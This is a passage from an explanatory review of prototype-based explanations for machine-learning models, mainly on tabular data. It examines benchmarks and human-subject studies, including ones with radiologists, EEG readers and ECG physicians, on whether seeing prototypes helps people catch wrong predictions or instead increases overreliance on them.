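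PIPNet had the highest accuracy on all four datasets and did best on most measures of compactness. But none of the 22 metrics measures whether the best-matching prototypes supply most of the class score, which is one of the seven checks. Saralajew and colleagues found that PIPNet failed this check when it misclassified a fish crow as a raven.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes*, address a different problem, detecting that the data have changed after training. They select prototypes that explain a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and compare the sets from before and after a change. Their three measures are mean minimal distance, mean centroid displacement and prototype reassignment impact. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes the approach as comparing the number of prototypes,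 their positions and the content of their neighbourhoods. The measures worked on synthetic data, and a prototype-based method detected changes about as well as established detectors.

A clinic could use such comparisons to notice that its patients no longer resemble those in the training data. A builder could also compare two training runs this way in the stability check. These comparisons don't test whether a displayed prototype explains a prediction, and a random forest doesn't use the prototypes to classify.

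### The missing benchmark

Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that no tabular benchmark has known concepts, meaning combinations of value ranges that determine the class. Researchers therefore inspect prototype parts by eye and may mistake a chance pattern for a medical one. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic tables in which concepts chosen in advance determine the class. The artificial tables used to test ProtoGate partly meet this need because Jiang and colleagues knew which columns mattered, but a benchmark for prototype parts also needs known value ranges.

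Suppose the planted rule is that patients with a bilirubin of at least 3 and an albumin below 3.5 die, and a network learns a part with a bilirubin of at least 3.43 and an albumin below 3.7. If 40 patients match the rule, 50 match the part and 35 match both, the overlap is 64% (35 of the 55 patients who match either). A good benchmark would also include columns that correlate with the planted ones and a leaked column like N_Days, to test which columns the network uses.

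A benchmark with known prototypes would test what a network has learned, not whether the prototypes it displays explain its predictions. Monke and colleagues note that a badly trained model would score poorly on such a benchmark even if its explanation correctly described its own reasoning. A model could also score well because one of its parts matches the planted rule perfectly, even though its prediction head gives that part almost no weight. Builders would still have to calculate each prototype's contribution to the prediction and delete prototypes to find out whether the model uses the ones it displays.

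## Judging whether prototypes help lay people and analysts

Deleting a prototype shows whether the model uses it, but only an experiment with people can show whether seeing the prototype helps them make better decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) cites an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involve people. It reviews 97 studies that did, covering explanations of all kinds. In these studies, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding.

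### How to run the experiment

To find out what prototypes add, a builder needs reviewers to judge records under three conditions: without the model's help, with its prediction, and with its prediction and prototypes. Without the prediction-only condition, the builder can't tell whether a gain comes from the prototypes or from the prediction. The records need known outcomes, and no reviewer should judge the same record twice, because she may remember her earlier answer. The builder can rotate the records so that each one appears under all three conditions, each time to a different reviewer.

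The builder also has to count separately the records the model gets wrong. In an invented example, reviewers judge 100 loan applications, each with two possible outcomes, and the model is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| With the prediction | 75% | 50% | 70% |
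| With the prediction and prototypes | 90% | 25% | 77% |

Adding prototypes raises overall accuracy from 70% to 77%, but reviewers catch only 5 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. Their overreliance, the share of wrong predictions they accept, rises from 50% to 75%. They also make 12 more correct decisions on the applications the model got right, so showing prototypes does more harm than good if a missed error costs the lender more than 2.4 times what one of those extra correct decisions is worth. Reviewers would have been more accurate, at 80%, if they had accepted every prediction.

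The overall figure also depends on the mix of records. If the builder had used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%. Someone who reads only the overall result could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same display.

Some researchers measure trust by how often people agree with the model. In the example, agreement rises from 70% to 87%, which would look like a success even though people now accept most of the model's errors. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Bansal and others on text tasks, where explanations improved people's answers when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

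Twenty wrong predictions are too few to estimate precisely how often reviewers catch errors. If one reviewer catches half of them, the standard error is 11 percentage points. Adding reviewers helps, but a single misleading record can fool all of them, so the builder also needs more wrong predictions. Including extra errors in the test may make reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work. The builder can reweight the results to match the model's real error rate, but this doesn't correct for the added suspicion.

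A fourth condition would show the prediction beside a random real record of the predicted class. People might accept a prediction more readily when any case accompanies it, even one that doesn't resemble the new record. *Proto-lm* (2023), which introduced a prototype network for text, used a control of this kind. Annotators tried to reproduce the network's outputs, and the network's own prototypes helped them more than random ones did. This suggests that the choice of prototype matters for predicting the network's outputs, but it doesn't show that the annotators would have noticed the network's errors.

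The builder should record the time per decision and ask reviewers whether they like the display, but report both separately from accuracy. Reviewers may like a display that makes them worse at catching errors, and a display that doesn't change any decisions may still be useful if it saves a minute per application.

### The cognitive case for prototypes

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue from psychology that prototypes should help people who have no training in machine learning. They draw on Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s on how people form categories. As they describe it, people decide what something is by comparing it with a typical member of a category, whereas classifiers usually learn borders between classes. A prototype shows people the typical case, which they would otherwise have to reconstruct from a list of weights or a description of the border.

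They also appeal to chunking, the way people remember several items as one unit. A large floor area, a central location and a recent construction date together describe a luxury property, so a reader who recognises that idea has only one thing to remember. This works only if a prototype part matches an idea the reader already has. If a part combined copper, cholesterol and days since registration, the reader would still have to remember three separate facts.

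Karolczak and Stefanowski's last argument, about errors, is that people who compare the model's prototype with their own idea of a typical case should notice when the two don't match, and then think harder. They liken this to cognitive forcing, meaning interventions that interrupt quick judgements and make people analyse a decision. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which such interventions reduced overreliance, but that experiment doesn't show whether prototypes have the same effect.

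Comparing a record with its displayed prototype may not help a reviewer spot a wrong prediction. Under the nearest-prototype rule, a model makes an error when a record lies closer to a prototype of the wrong class than to any prototype of the right one. The displayed prototype will therefore often look similar to the record even when the prediction is wrong. In the diabetes example, the new patient is one typical spread below prototype B on both columns. If she never develops diabetes, the prediction was wrong, but nothing in the display would have looked odd to a reviewer. A mismatch is a more useful warning when a record is far from every prototype, or when an encoder has matched two records that differ in the original features.

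Karolczak and Stefanowski also note that people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case (the representativeness heuristic). They count this in favour of prototypes, but it can mislead people when one class is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent, and 80% of the fraudulent payments and 10% of the others resemble the fraud prototype. Then 16 fraudulent and 98 legitimate payments resemble it, so a payment that matches has only a 14% chance of being fraudulent. An analyst who sees a close match may assume a much higher chance. Printing both counts beside the prototype would let her work out the actual chance.

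The cognitive case for prototypes is best treated as a hypothesis until experiments test it. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves criticise evaluations that measure satisfaction instead of performance. They have stronger evidence against lists of feature weights, citing an experiment in which people who saw a model's weights became worse at detecting its mistakes. However, that result doesn't show that prototypes work better.

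### Predicting what a network will do with a table

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a prototype network on tabular data. They measured simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output on new inputs. This differs from asking people to make the right decision, because a participant who expects the model to be wrong has to give the wrong answer.

The experiment used Adult, the census income dataset that PTaRL and XNNTab also used. Hase and Bansal's network measured distance in a latent space, had 20 prototypes per class, and used the nearest-prototype rule. Its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary network. Participants saw the class score, the most similar prototype, and scores for how much each of up to six columns contributed to the match. They therefore had an annotated prototype, which gives more information than most prototype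 displays.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part twice with a different dataset and type of explanation, and Hase and Bansal used 39 tests in their analysis. Each test had two parts:

- In the forward test, participants studied 16 records with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new records. They studied the same 16 records again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
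- In the counterfactual test, they saw a record, its true class, the model's prediction and an altered version of the record. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Hase and Bansal balanced the records so that the model was right on half of them and half of the alterations left its prediction unchanged. Participants therefore could not do well by guessing the true class or by always expecting the prediction to stay the same. In the forward test, participants saw explanations only for records they were not tested on, so an explanation could not give away the answer.

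They compared prototypes with three other explanations and a combination of all four. LIME approximates the model around one record with a weighted sum of a few columns. Anchor gives conditions under which the prediction will probably stay the same. The decision-boundary method lists a few changes that would move the record into the other class. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins, and participants' ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

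| | Change on the table, both tests | Rating on the table | Change in counterfactual tests, table and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

On the tabular data, prototypes hardly changed accuracy, and only LIME had a clear benefit. But the margins of error are wide because each combination of method and data had only about four tests. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between LIME and prototypes on the tabular data could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in favour of prototypes to 23 points in favour of LIME. The results therefore don't establish that prototypes are less helpful than LIME.

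The gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests looks more encouraging. Hase and Bansal consider it a real effect and write that prototypes did well in these tests for both tables and text. I would treat it as a result that needs further testing, because they compared five methods on two kinds of test, and ten independent comparisons have about a 28% chance of producing at least one result this clear by luck. The figure also combines results from the census table and film reviews. If prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the table alone, and participants answered equal numbers of questions in both tests, accuracy in the forward test must have fallen by about 6 points for the average gain to be 1.7.

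Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the record in question. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, which some said was difficult. A reviewer would normally have the prototype in front of her, so the counterfactual test is closer to her situation in that respect.

Showing one prototype may also give people too little information. Suppose a reviewer in the diabetes example sees only prototype B (glucose 6.8, body mass index 32) and has to predict what happens if the new patient's glucose falls from 6.3 to 5.7. The class changes because the patient is then closer to prototype A, but the reviewer can't work this out without seeing A. LIME gives her a weight for each of the main columns, which at least shows her which way a change will push the prediction. A builder could test whether seeing the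 closest prototype of each class lets reviewers predict such changes as well as they can with LIME.

Participants rated whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", but these ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. On the tabular data, the combination received the second-highest rating and produced the smallest gain. Hase and Bansal also checked individual answers on this data. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so there may be no relationship. Prototypes received the lowest rating on the tabular data, which is some evidence about whether people would want to use them but little evidence about whether they should.

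### What lay people read into an example

A low rating could mean that people misunderstand what a prototype is. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The interviews covered four decisions, including two that used tabular data (setting the price of a house and checking one's own risk of diabetes). Participants received cards showing twelve forms of explanation and chose, ranked and combined those they found useful. Because the cards contained made-up content, the interviews show how people interpret the forms but not whether a working system would improve their decisions.

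Jin and colleagues distinguished similar examples, which are close to the person's own record and may have any prediction, from typical examples, which represent a class. Most participants took both to be similar examples, and only a few realised that a typical example stands for the average case. So if the diabetes system shows someone a class prototype, which is a typical patient, she may think the system has found a person like her.

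Similar examples could persuade people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One participant said that reading about someone with diabetes "that sounds a lot like me" convinced her emotionally in a way that the system's performance figures did not. Another called similar examples "a proof" for a final decision. Both reactions would be just as strong if the prediction were wrong, so they could plausibly lead to the overreliance in the loan example, though the interviews didn't measure it.

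Examples with conflicting predictions confused people. One participant complained that such a card offered "too many choices". Jin and colleagues suggest that typical examples may avoid this problem because those of different classes are easier to tell apart. But conflicting examples can also help a reviewer see that a prediction is less certain, as when two of ProtoGate's three neighbours have a disease and one doesn't. Hiding the neighbour without the disease would make the display easier to read, but it would also make the prediction look safer than it is. A short sentence such as "two of the three closest patients had the disease" might convey the uncertainty without confusing people.

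Some participants didn't want to read other people's records. Others asked for a table that placed the examples next to their own record and highlighted the important features, which one participant likened to product comparisons on shopping sites. This fits Hase and Bansal's suggestion that prototypes help most when shown beside the record they explain.

A few participants saw a use for typical examples beyond judging a single prediction. When asked how she would check the diabetes system for bias, one said she would become suspicious if the typical case were a man with characteristics quite different from hers. She was in effect checking coverage, meaning whether the model had a prototype for people like her. Most participants did not use typical examples this way, so a builder who wants lay people to make this check would have to explain it to them.

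### Whether people prefer examples

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked a simpler question of many more people. They recruited 455 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 4,970 usable answers. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and the participant chose the better explanation.

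| Data | Preferred explanation | How often people chose it when it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Examples | 89.6% |
| Heartbeat signals | Examples | 84.8% |
| Spoken words | Examples | 70.9% |
| Short texts | LIME | 70.4% |

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite this study as showing that people consistently prefer examples, and understand them better, across images, text and audio. The result for text contradicts the claim about preference. Participants chose between explanations, and those choices show only which ones they liked, so they don't support the claim about comprehension.

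Jeyakumar and colleagues left tables out because they expected people to use linear models or decision trees for them. Any guess about what participants would have preferred for tables depends on why their preference for text differed from the rest. People can compare two photographs or two heartbeat curves at a glance, even if they know nothing about cardiology. As Jeyakumar and colleagues acknowledge, the average participant probably couldn't judge a heartbeat on their own, so a similar-looking curve may have been the only explanation that was meaningful to them. An example text takes more reading, while LIME marks the important words in the text the person has already read.

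A table row is more like a text than a photograph in this respect. The low rating of prototypes on the census table is consistent with this, as is the reluctance of some of Jin and colleagues' participants to read other people's records. The result for text may therefore be a better guide to tables than the result for photographs, at least for complete rows. Prototype parts could change this by reducing how much there is to read, but that would need to be tested separately.

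Jeyakumar and colleagues also compared examples with different alternatives for different types of data. For sound and heartbeats, they did not use LIME or Anchor, but compared examples with methods that highlight sections of a curve, some of them designed for images. Their examples were post-hoc explanations, namely the training cases with the most similar values in the network's last convolutional layer.

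### Predicting a vote without seeing a resemblance

People can sometimes predict a prototype network's output very well while rejecting most of the similarities it relies on. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) compares six networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. In one experiment, Mechanical Turk participants judged whether the highlighted part of a photograph showed the same thing as the prototype the network had matched to it. In another, participants saw the ten most similar prototypes, with a relative confidence and a class number for each, and guessed which class the network had chosen.

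| | Accepted the similarity | Guessed the network's choice |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| SPARROW | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ProtoTree | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 31.7% | 48.8% |

A participant could guess the network's choice from the class numbers alone, so the two columns don't conflict. If eight of the ten prototypes belong to class 4 and have high confidence, class 4 is the obvious answer, whatever the pictures show. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so participants saw three numbers for each prototype and could not simply count them.

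Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten displayed prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's choice. This made the task fair, but it removed the cases where the display would have misled people. For ProtoPool on the bird photographs, the ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of the network's choices.

This design accounts for much of the difference from Hase and Bansal's forward test, where prototypes brought no improvement. Davoodi and colleagues explained the prediction that participants had to guess, whereas Hase and Bansal explained other records, so their participants had to learn how the network behaves in general. A builder could use Davoodi and colleagues' design to test whether reviewers can follow the steps of one prediction, but not whether they can anticipate where the model will go wrong.

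A reviewer of tabular predictions could take the same shortcut. If four of the five closest applicants defaulted, she can tell that the model predicts default without checking whether any of them resembles the new applicant. She would then score almost perfectly on a test of simulatability and accept every error. A builder can detect this by asking her to judge the resemblance before she sees which applicants defaulted, then checking whether her judgement affects her decision.

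Karolczak and Stefanowski cite Davoodi and colleagues as evidence that prototype parts make a model easier to interpret. Davoodi and colleagues' experiments compared networks with each other and had no condition in which people worked without prototypes, so they can't show that prototypes improve interpretability. They do show that a prototype can be clear on its own but poorly matched to an input. Participants accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes as showing a relevant part of the subject, but they accepted fewer than half of its matches. Reviewers working with tabular data should likewise judge the prototype and the match separately.

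### Nearest records, class prototypes and counterexamples

Studies that seem to disagree about whether examples help may have tested different kinds of example. In a hypothetical case, a model predicts that a loan applicant will default, and the lender could show the analyst any of three records.

| | Income | Debt | Years in current job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | $42,000 | $9,000 | 2 | ? |
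| Nearest record | $41,000 | $9,500 | 2 | defaulted |
| Class prototype | $28,000 | $15,000 | 1 | defaulted |
| Counterexample | $43,000 | $8,500 | 3 | repaid |

The nearest record makes the prediction look convincing because an almost identical applicant defaulted. The class prototype might make the analyst doubt the prediction, since the applicant earns much more and owes much less than the typical defaulter. The counterexample, which is the closest applicant who repaid, shows that the decision is close. All three records are accurate, and the model's prediction is the same each time. An experiment with nearest records could therefore find more overreliance than one with class prototypes, even with the same participants, data and model.

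Jeyakumar and colleagues used nearest records, and Hase and Bansal used the closest of 20 prototypes per class, which falls somewhere between a nearest record and a class prototype. Gallée and colleagues summarise a more favourable result on tables and text from a 2023 experiment by Chen (not the Chen who introduced ProtoPNet). Chen compared examples with feature-based explanations and concluded that prototypes gave "strong and accurate signals of prediction unreliability". This is the effect Karolczak and Stefanowski hope for. It would make much more sense if participants saw examples that differed visibly from the case in question, as the class prototype does here, than if they saw only close matches from the predicted class.

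The studies also measured different things. Chen's participants made decisions about the cases themselves, while Hase and Bansal's predicted a model's output. A prototype that looks unlike the applicant could help an analyst reject a wrong prediction without helping her guess what the model will predict next. Prototypes that do little for simulatability on the census table could therefore still help people make decisions.

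The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the crowd workers and the people Jin and colleagues interviewed were not judging cases from their own jobs. A credit or fraud analyst might do better because she has seen thousands of applications and knows when a typical case is out of date. But she has only a few minutes per case, so she might also accept a prediction too quickly when she sees a close match. A lender can test this by giving its analysts old applications with known outcomes and randomly assigning them to see the prediction alone or with one of the three kinds of record. If the model is wrong on 5% of applications, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 10 errors, so the lender should add more errors from its files before comparing how many each group catches.

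## Judging whether prototypes help clinicians

Gallée and colleagues tested prototypes on six radiologists at the University Hospital of Ulm, who judged whether lung nodules on CT scans were malignant. Four were senior radiologists with more than nine years of experience, and two were junior doctors with three years or less. Five of the six assess such nodules every day.

### Radiologists and lung nodules

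The model in the study first scores features that radiologists look for, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its margin is, and then predicts malignancy on a scale from 1 to 5. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model stores several latent vectors for each feature, each linked to the real training image closest to it on that feature. For a new nodule, the model finds the closest stored vector for each feature, copies that prototype's score, and passes the prototype's vector to the layer that predicts malignancy. A prototype therefore shows a radiologist a nodule that is similar on one feature, such as roundness, rather than a similar patient.

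The radiologists judged 36 nodules, 12 with each of three displays: the malignancy prediction alone, the prediction with feature scores, and the prediction with scores and prototype images. The model was right on half of the nodules in each group. A malignancy rating counted as accurate if it was within one point of the reference.

When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate when they saw the scores, and most accurate when they also saw the prototype images. When the model was wrong, the scores made little difference, but accuracy was lower when the prototype images were added. This is surprising, because each score comes from the prototype in the image, and seeing the image gave the radiologists a chance to notice a poor match. The study didn't test prototypes without scores, so it can't isolate the effect of the prototypes.

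The evidence is weak. Each accuracy figure comes from six radiologists judging six nodules. The standard error would be about 8 percentage points for 36 independent judgements with an accuracy near 50%, but these judgements were not independent because the radiologists saw the same nodules. The three displays also used different nodules, so the third group may have contained more misleading ones. Gallée and colleagues show the accuracies only as plots and report no statistical test.

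The radiologists were "rather confident" in correct predictions with every display. But their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as they saw more explanation, whereas a good explanation would have lowered it.

Half of the predictions in the test were wrong, but the model's reported accuracy is 93%. At that accuracy, adding prototypes would reduce the radiologists' overall accuracy only if it lowered their accuracy on wrong predictions by more than 13 times as many percentage points as it raised their accuracy on right ones. A hospital might still reject the display, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

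The radiologists' opinions would not have revealed the problem. Three of the six said the prototypes helped them judge malignancy, and four said the prototypes made their work easier. They described the explanations as a second opinion, and one commented that the examples could draw the eye back to parts of a nodule missed at first. They also worried that beginners would rely on the model too much.

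In the test, the clinicians saw a single slice with fixed contrast and no patient history, although they usually scroll through the whole scan. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this made them less confident and easier to influence.

### A large gain in reading EEGs

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger benefit. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and intensive care units use it to detect seizures and other harmful patterns. Eight health workers who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, sorted 100 recordings into six classes. They sorted the same recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. The help was a comparable prototype recording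 and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities.

Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and the individual results confirm both figures. Every reader improved, by between 11 and 39 points. The order of the two rounds explains little of this:

| | Readers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided round first | 5 | 46% | 73% |
| Aided round first | 3 | 49% | 69% |

The three readers who started with the model's help worked unaided in the second round. They were 20 points less accurate in that round, even though they had already seen every recording, so practice can't explain the improvement with the model's help.

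Barnett and colleagues also state that each reader's improvement was statistically significant. For the reader who improved least, this depends on using a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that help makes people worse. In a two-sided test, the p-value would double from 0.043 to 0.086. The average gain is about seven standard errors above zero, so it would be significant in either test.

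The study shows that the whole display helped, but not that the prototypes did, because the readers always saw the prototype and the probabilities together. Someone who is right 47% of the time can improve a great deal by copying a better model's answer without looking at the prototype. Barnett and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on the 100 recordings or how the readers did when it was wrong, so the results don't show whether the readers caught its errors.

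Average agreement between pairs of readers also rose, from 47% to 62%. Agreement would rise if they all followed the same model, so the increase adds little to the accuracy result.

Judging from the comments, much of the help may have come from the probabilities. One reader called them useful, another wanted more diverse prototypes, and a third said that the model "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". All seven who answered the final survey said they would recommend the system to people learning to read these patterns. Readers took an average of 32 seconds per decision with the system's help and 25 without it.

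The recordings Barnett and colleagues chose were probably easier to classify than those in an intensive care unit, because experts largely agreed on them. In the full dataset, two experts agreed on only 52% of the recordings.

Someone building a prototype network for tabular data could still copy one of their precautions, which was to use a recording as a prototype only if at least 20 experts had labelled it. A hospital could likewise limit prototypes to patients whose diagnosis a later test had confirmed, so that clinicians wouldn't be shown doubtful cases.

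### Radiologists who doubted the matches

*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the prototypes themselves, using a ProtoPNet trained to tell benign from cancerous lesions in breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles. The study had scans from only 101 patients. ProtoPNet's balanced accuracy was 70%, compared with 64% for a similar network without prototypes.

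Two experienced radiologists used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the clinical relevance of ten prototypes, the resemblance in 22 matches, and their trust in 22 explained classifications. The table shows the number of scores of 3 or more.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of benign prototypes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.4 |
| Relevance of malignant prototypes | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
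| Resemblance between lesion and prototype | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 2.55 |

The low scores for the malignant prototypes are the most worrying result, since a doctor would rely on those prototypes to recognise cancer. Every ProtoPNet prototype is a real piece of a training image after projection, but that did not make these ones medically meaningful.

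One radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, and suggested that the computer probably reads a different greyscale. But the match may simply have been bad, and a clinician who excuses it like this could accept a prediction despite seeing that its explanation makes no sense.

Some of the low trust may have been warranted, because at an accuracy of about 70%, six or seven of 22 classifications would be wrong. Berti and colleagues don't separate the trust scores by whether the model was right. They also didn't ask the radiologists to make diagnoses with and without the prototypes, so the study can't show whether the prototypes would change a decision for better or worse.

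### Similar heartbeats, including ones that disagree

Examples helped doctors resist wrong predictions in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021). Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and 3 final-year medical students to judge single heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. A network sorted the beats into a normal class and three abnormal ones. The participants used three displays:

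- The highlights display gave the predicted class and its probability, and used LIME to mark the parts of the curve that mattered most.
- The neighbours display gave the classes of the 50 most similar training beats and let participants lay their curves over each other. The majority class was the prediction.
- The third display added an editor to the neighbours. Participants could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and watch the neighbours change.

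Each display came with 12 beats, of which the model predicted 8 correctly and 4 incorrectly. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

| | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Model wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants shown the highlights agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with right ones. When they saw the neighbours instead, their agreement with wrong predictions was 25 points lower, and their agreement with right predictions did not fall. The standard error of that difference is about 9 points if each participant's answers under the two displays were independent. But each display had only four wrong predictions, so one unusually convincing beat could have changed the result noticeably.

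Participants can refuse to agree with a wrong prediction without giving the right answer. They often wanted more information about the signal or the patient before deciding, which in a clinic could lead to a useful second test or an unnecessary delay.

Suresh and colleagues did not test a display that showed only the prediction, so part of the gap may come from harm done by the highlights. Seven participants leaned towards the right class at first and then found reasons to accept the model's wrong one. One physician began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had predicted "normal", and then pointed to features of the curve that would fit a normal beat.

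Participants could use the neighbours as evidence against the model's prediction as well as for it. For one beat, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike. The beat being classified had none, and neither did the neighbours from one of the abnormal classes. She chose that abnormal class and was right. If the display had shown only neighbours from the predicted class, she would not have had the abnormal ones for comparison.

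A difference in what the displays showed may explain why the neighbours in the ECG study reduced acceptance of wrong predictions while the prototypes in the lung study seemed to increase it. The lung display showed only the closest image for each feature, which supported the score beside it, whereas the ECG display also showed cases that pointed to other classes. The two studies differ in many other ways, including their data and comparison displays, so this explanation needs a direct test.

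Participants had trouble when the neighbours looked nothing like the new beat. One abnormal class made up only 2.7% of the training beats, so the network had few good matches for it, but participants did not realize this until the researchers explained it. A display for tables could avoid this confusion by showing the number of training patients in each class and that class's coverage.

The editor had little effect on agreement, although ten participants used it to test their ideas about the model. One expected that stretching a narrow beat would make the model classify it as normal, and became more confident in the prediction when it did. That confidence was justified only to the extent that the model's behaviour on the stretched beat is evidence about the original one.

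### What clinicians have seen of tabular explanations

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) studied a model for tabular data but did not include prototypes. Their participants were 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. The model used 55 columns of vital signs, laboratory values and demographic data, recorded over time, to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

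The study compared three types of explanation. Attributions score how much each value contributed to the prediction. Counterfactuals show which changes would take the patient out of the 5% at highest risk. Rules list conditions that would probably keep the patient in that group whatever the other values were. The first three rows of the table give average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2, and the last row gives the average number of changes participants made to their own list of the five most important columns.

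| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of columns | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them. The study can't show whether attributions improve decisions, because all five cases were synthetic patients whom the model had placed at high risk, and the participants did not have to predict an outcome. Greater trust in a wrong prediction would be harmful, and Brown and colleagues cite studies in which explanations of wrong predictions led to poorer decisions.

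Their results aren't direct evidence about prototypes, but two of the explanations resemble parts of a prototype display. A rule such as "heart rate above 92 and respiratory rate above 20" looks like one of MEDIC's prototype parts. Of 38 participants, 32 preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full rule, which supports keeping parts short. However, a patient meets every condition of a rule, while the cirrhosis patient in the MEDIC paper met only one of the four conditions in the second-ranked part, and clinicians may find such a partial match much harder to interpret.

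Each counterfactual resembles a counterexample, such as the loan applicant who repaid. The method creates it by replacing some of the patient's values with those of another patient in the training data. The participants therefore saw a few values from a real patient at lower risk, but not the whole record. Their ratings don't show how they would have judged the complete case.

Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted several types of explanation together, so a builder can offer both attributions and prototypes. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, which leaves fewer decisions for an explanation to affect. A hospital that wants both groups to use prototypes should test them with both.

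The evidence is weaker for the two medical systems with tabular prototypes. The claim that MEDIC is interpretable is based on a case study by its developers. Rana and colleagues used their interviews to design ProtoPal's advice, not to test whether doctors judge risk better with the prototypes. They are now extending the system so that medical staff can correct its prototypes. Those corrections could reveal prototypes that make no medical sense, but they wouldn't show whether the remaining ones help anyone catch a wrong prediction.

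### From images and signals to laboratory values

A radiologist can see in a moment whether two nodules look alike. The ECG display worked in a similar way, since overlapping curves look like a single line when the neighbours are consistent and like a tangle when they are not. Suresh and colleagues expected other types of data to need other ways of comparing examples. A clinician who compares a patient with three prototypes on 20 laboratory values has to read 60 pairs of numbers and judge whether each difference matters. The extra seven seconds per EEG are therefore a poor guide to how long a table would take.

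A builder can recover some of the visual comparison by drawing a number line for each column, with a dot for each similar patient and a different mark for the new one. A clinician could then see at once that the new patient's potassium lies outside the group's range. She would still miss unusual combinations of values, because each line shows only one column.

Tables also have an advantage over images, because a wrong match may be easier to prove in a table if someone reads the right row. The two radiologists in the tomosynthesis study often scored the same resemblance differently, and they had no number to settle the disagreement. But two clinicians who compare a lactate of 1.1 with one of 4.1 will agree that the values differ, and they know which one is normal.

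A table can also include information that the image studies left out. Four of the six radiologists in the lung study asked for details such as the patient's age, smoking history and earlier tumours. These are ordinary columns in a medical table, so a tabular prototype could show them directly. But it would lack whatever a doctor learns from the scan or from examining the patient.

The tendency to accept an explained prediction probably carries over to tables. It appeared with text in the experiment by Bansal and others and, less certainly, with the lung images, so it doesn't seem to depend on seeing a resemblance. Its strength with laboratory values is unknown. Reading row by row might make clinicians more critical, or it might tire them until they check only the first few values.

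### When a familiar case persuades too easily

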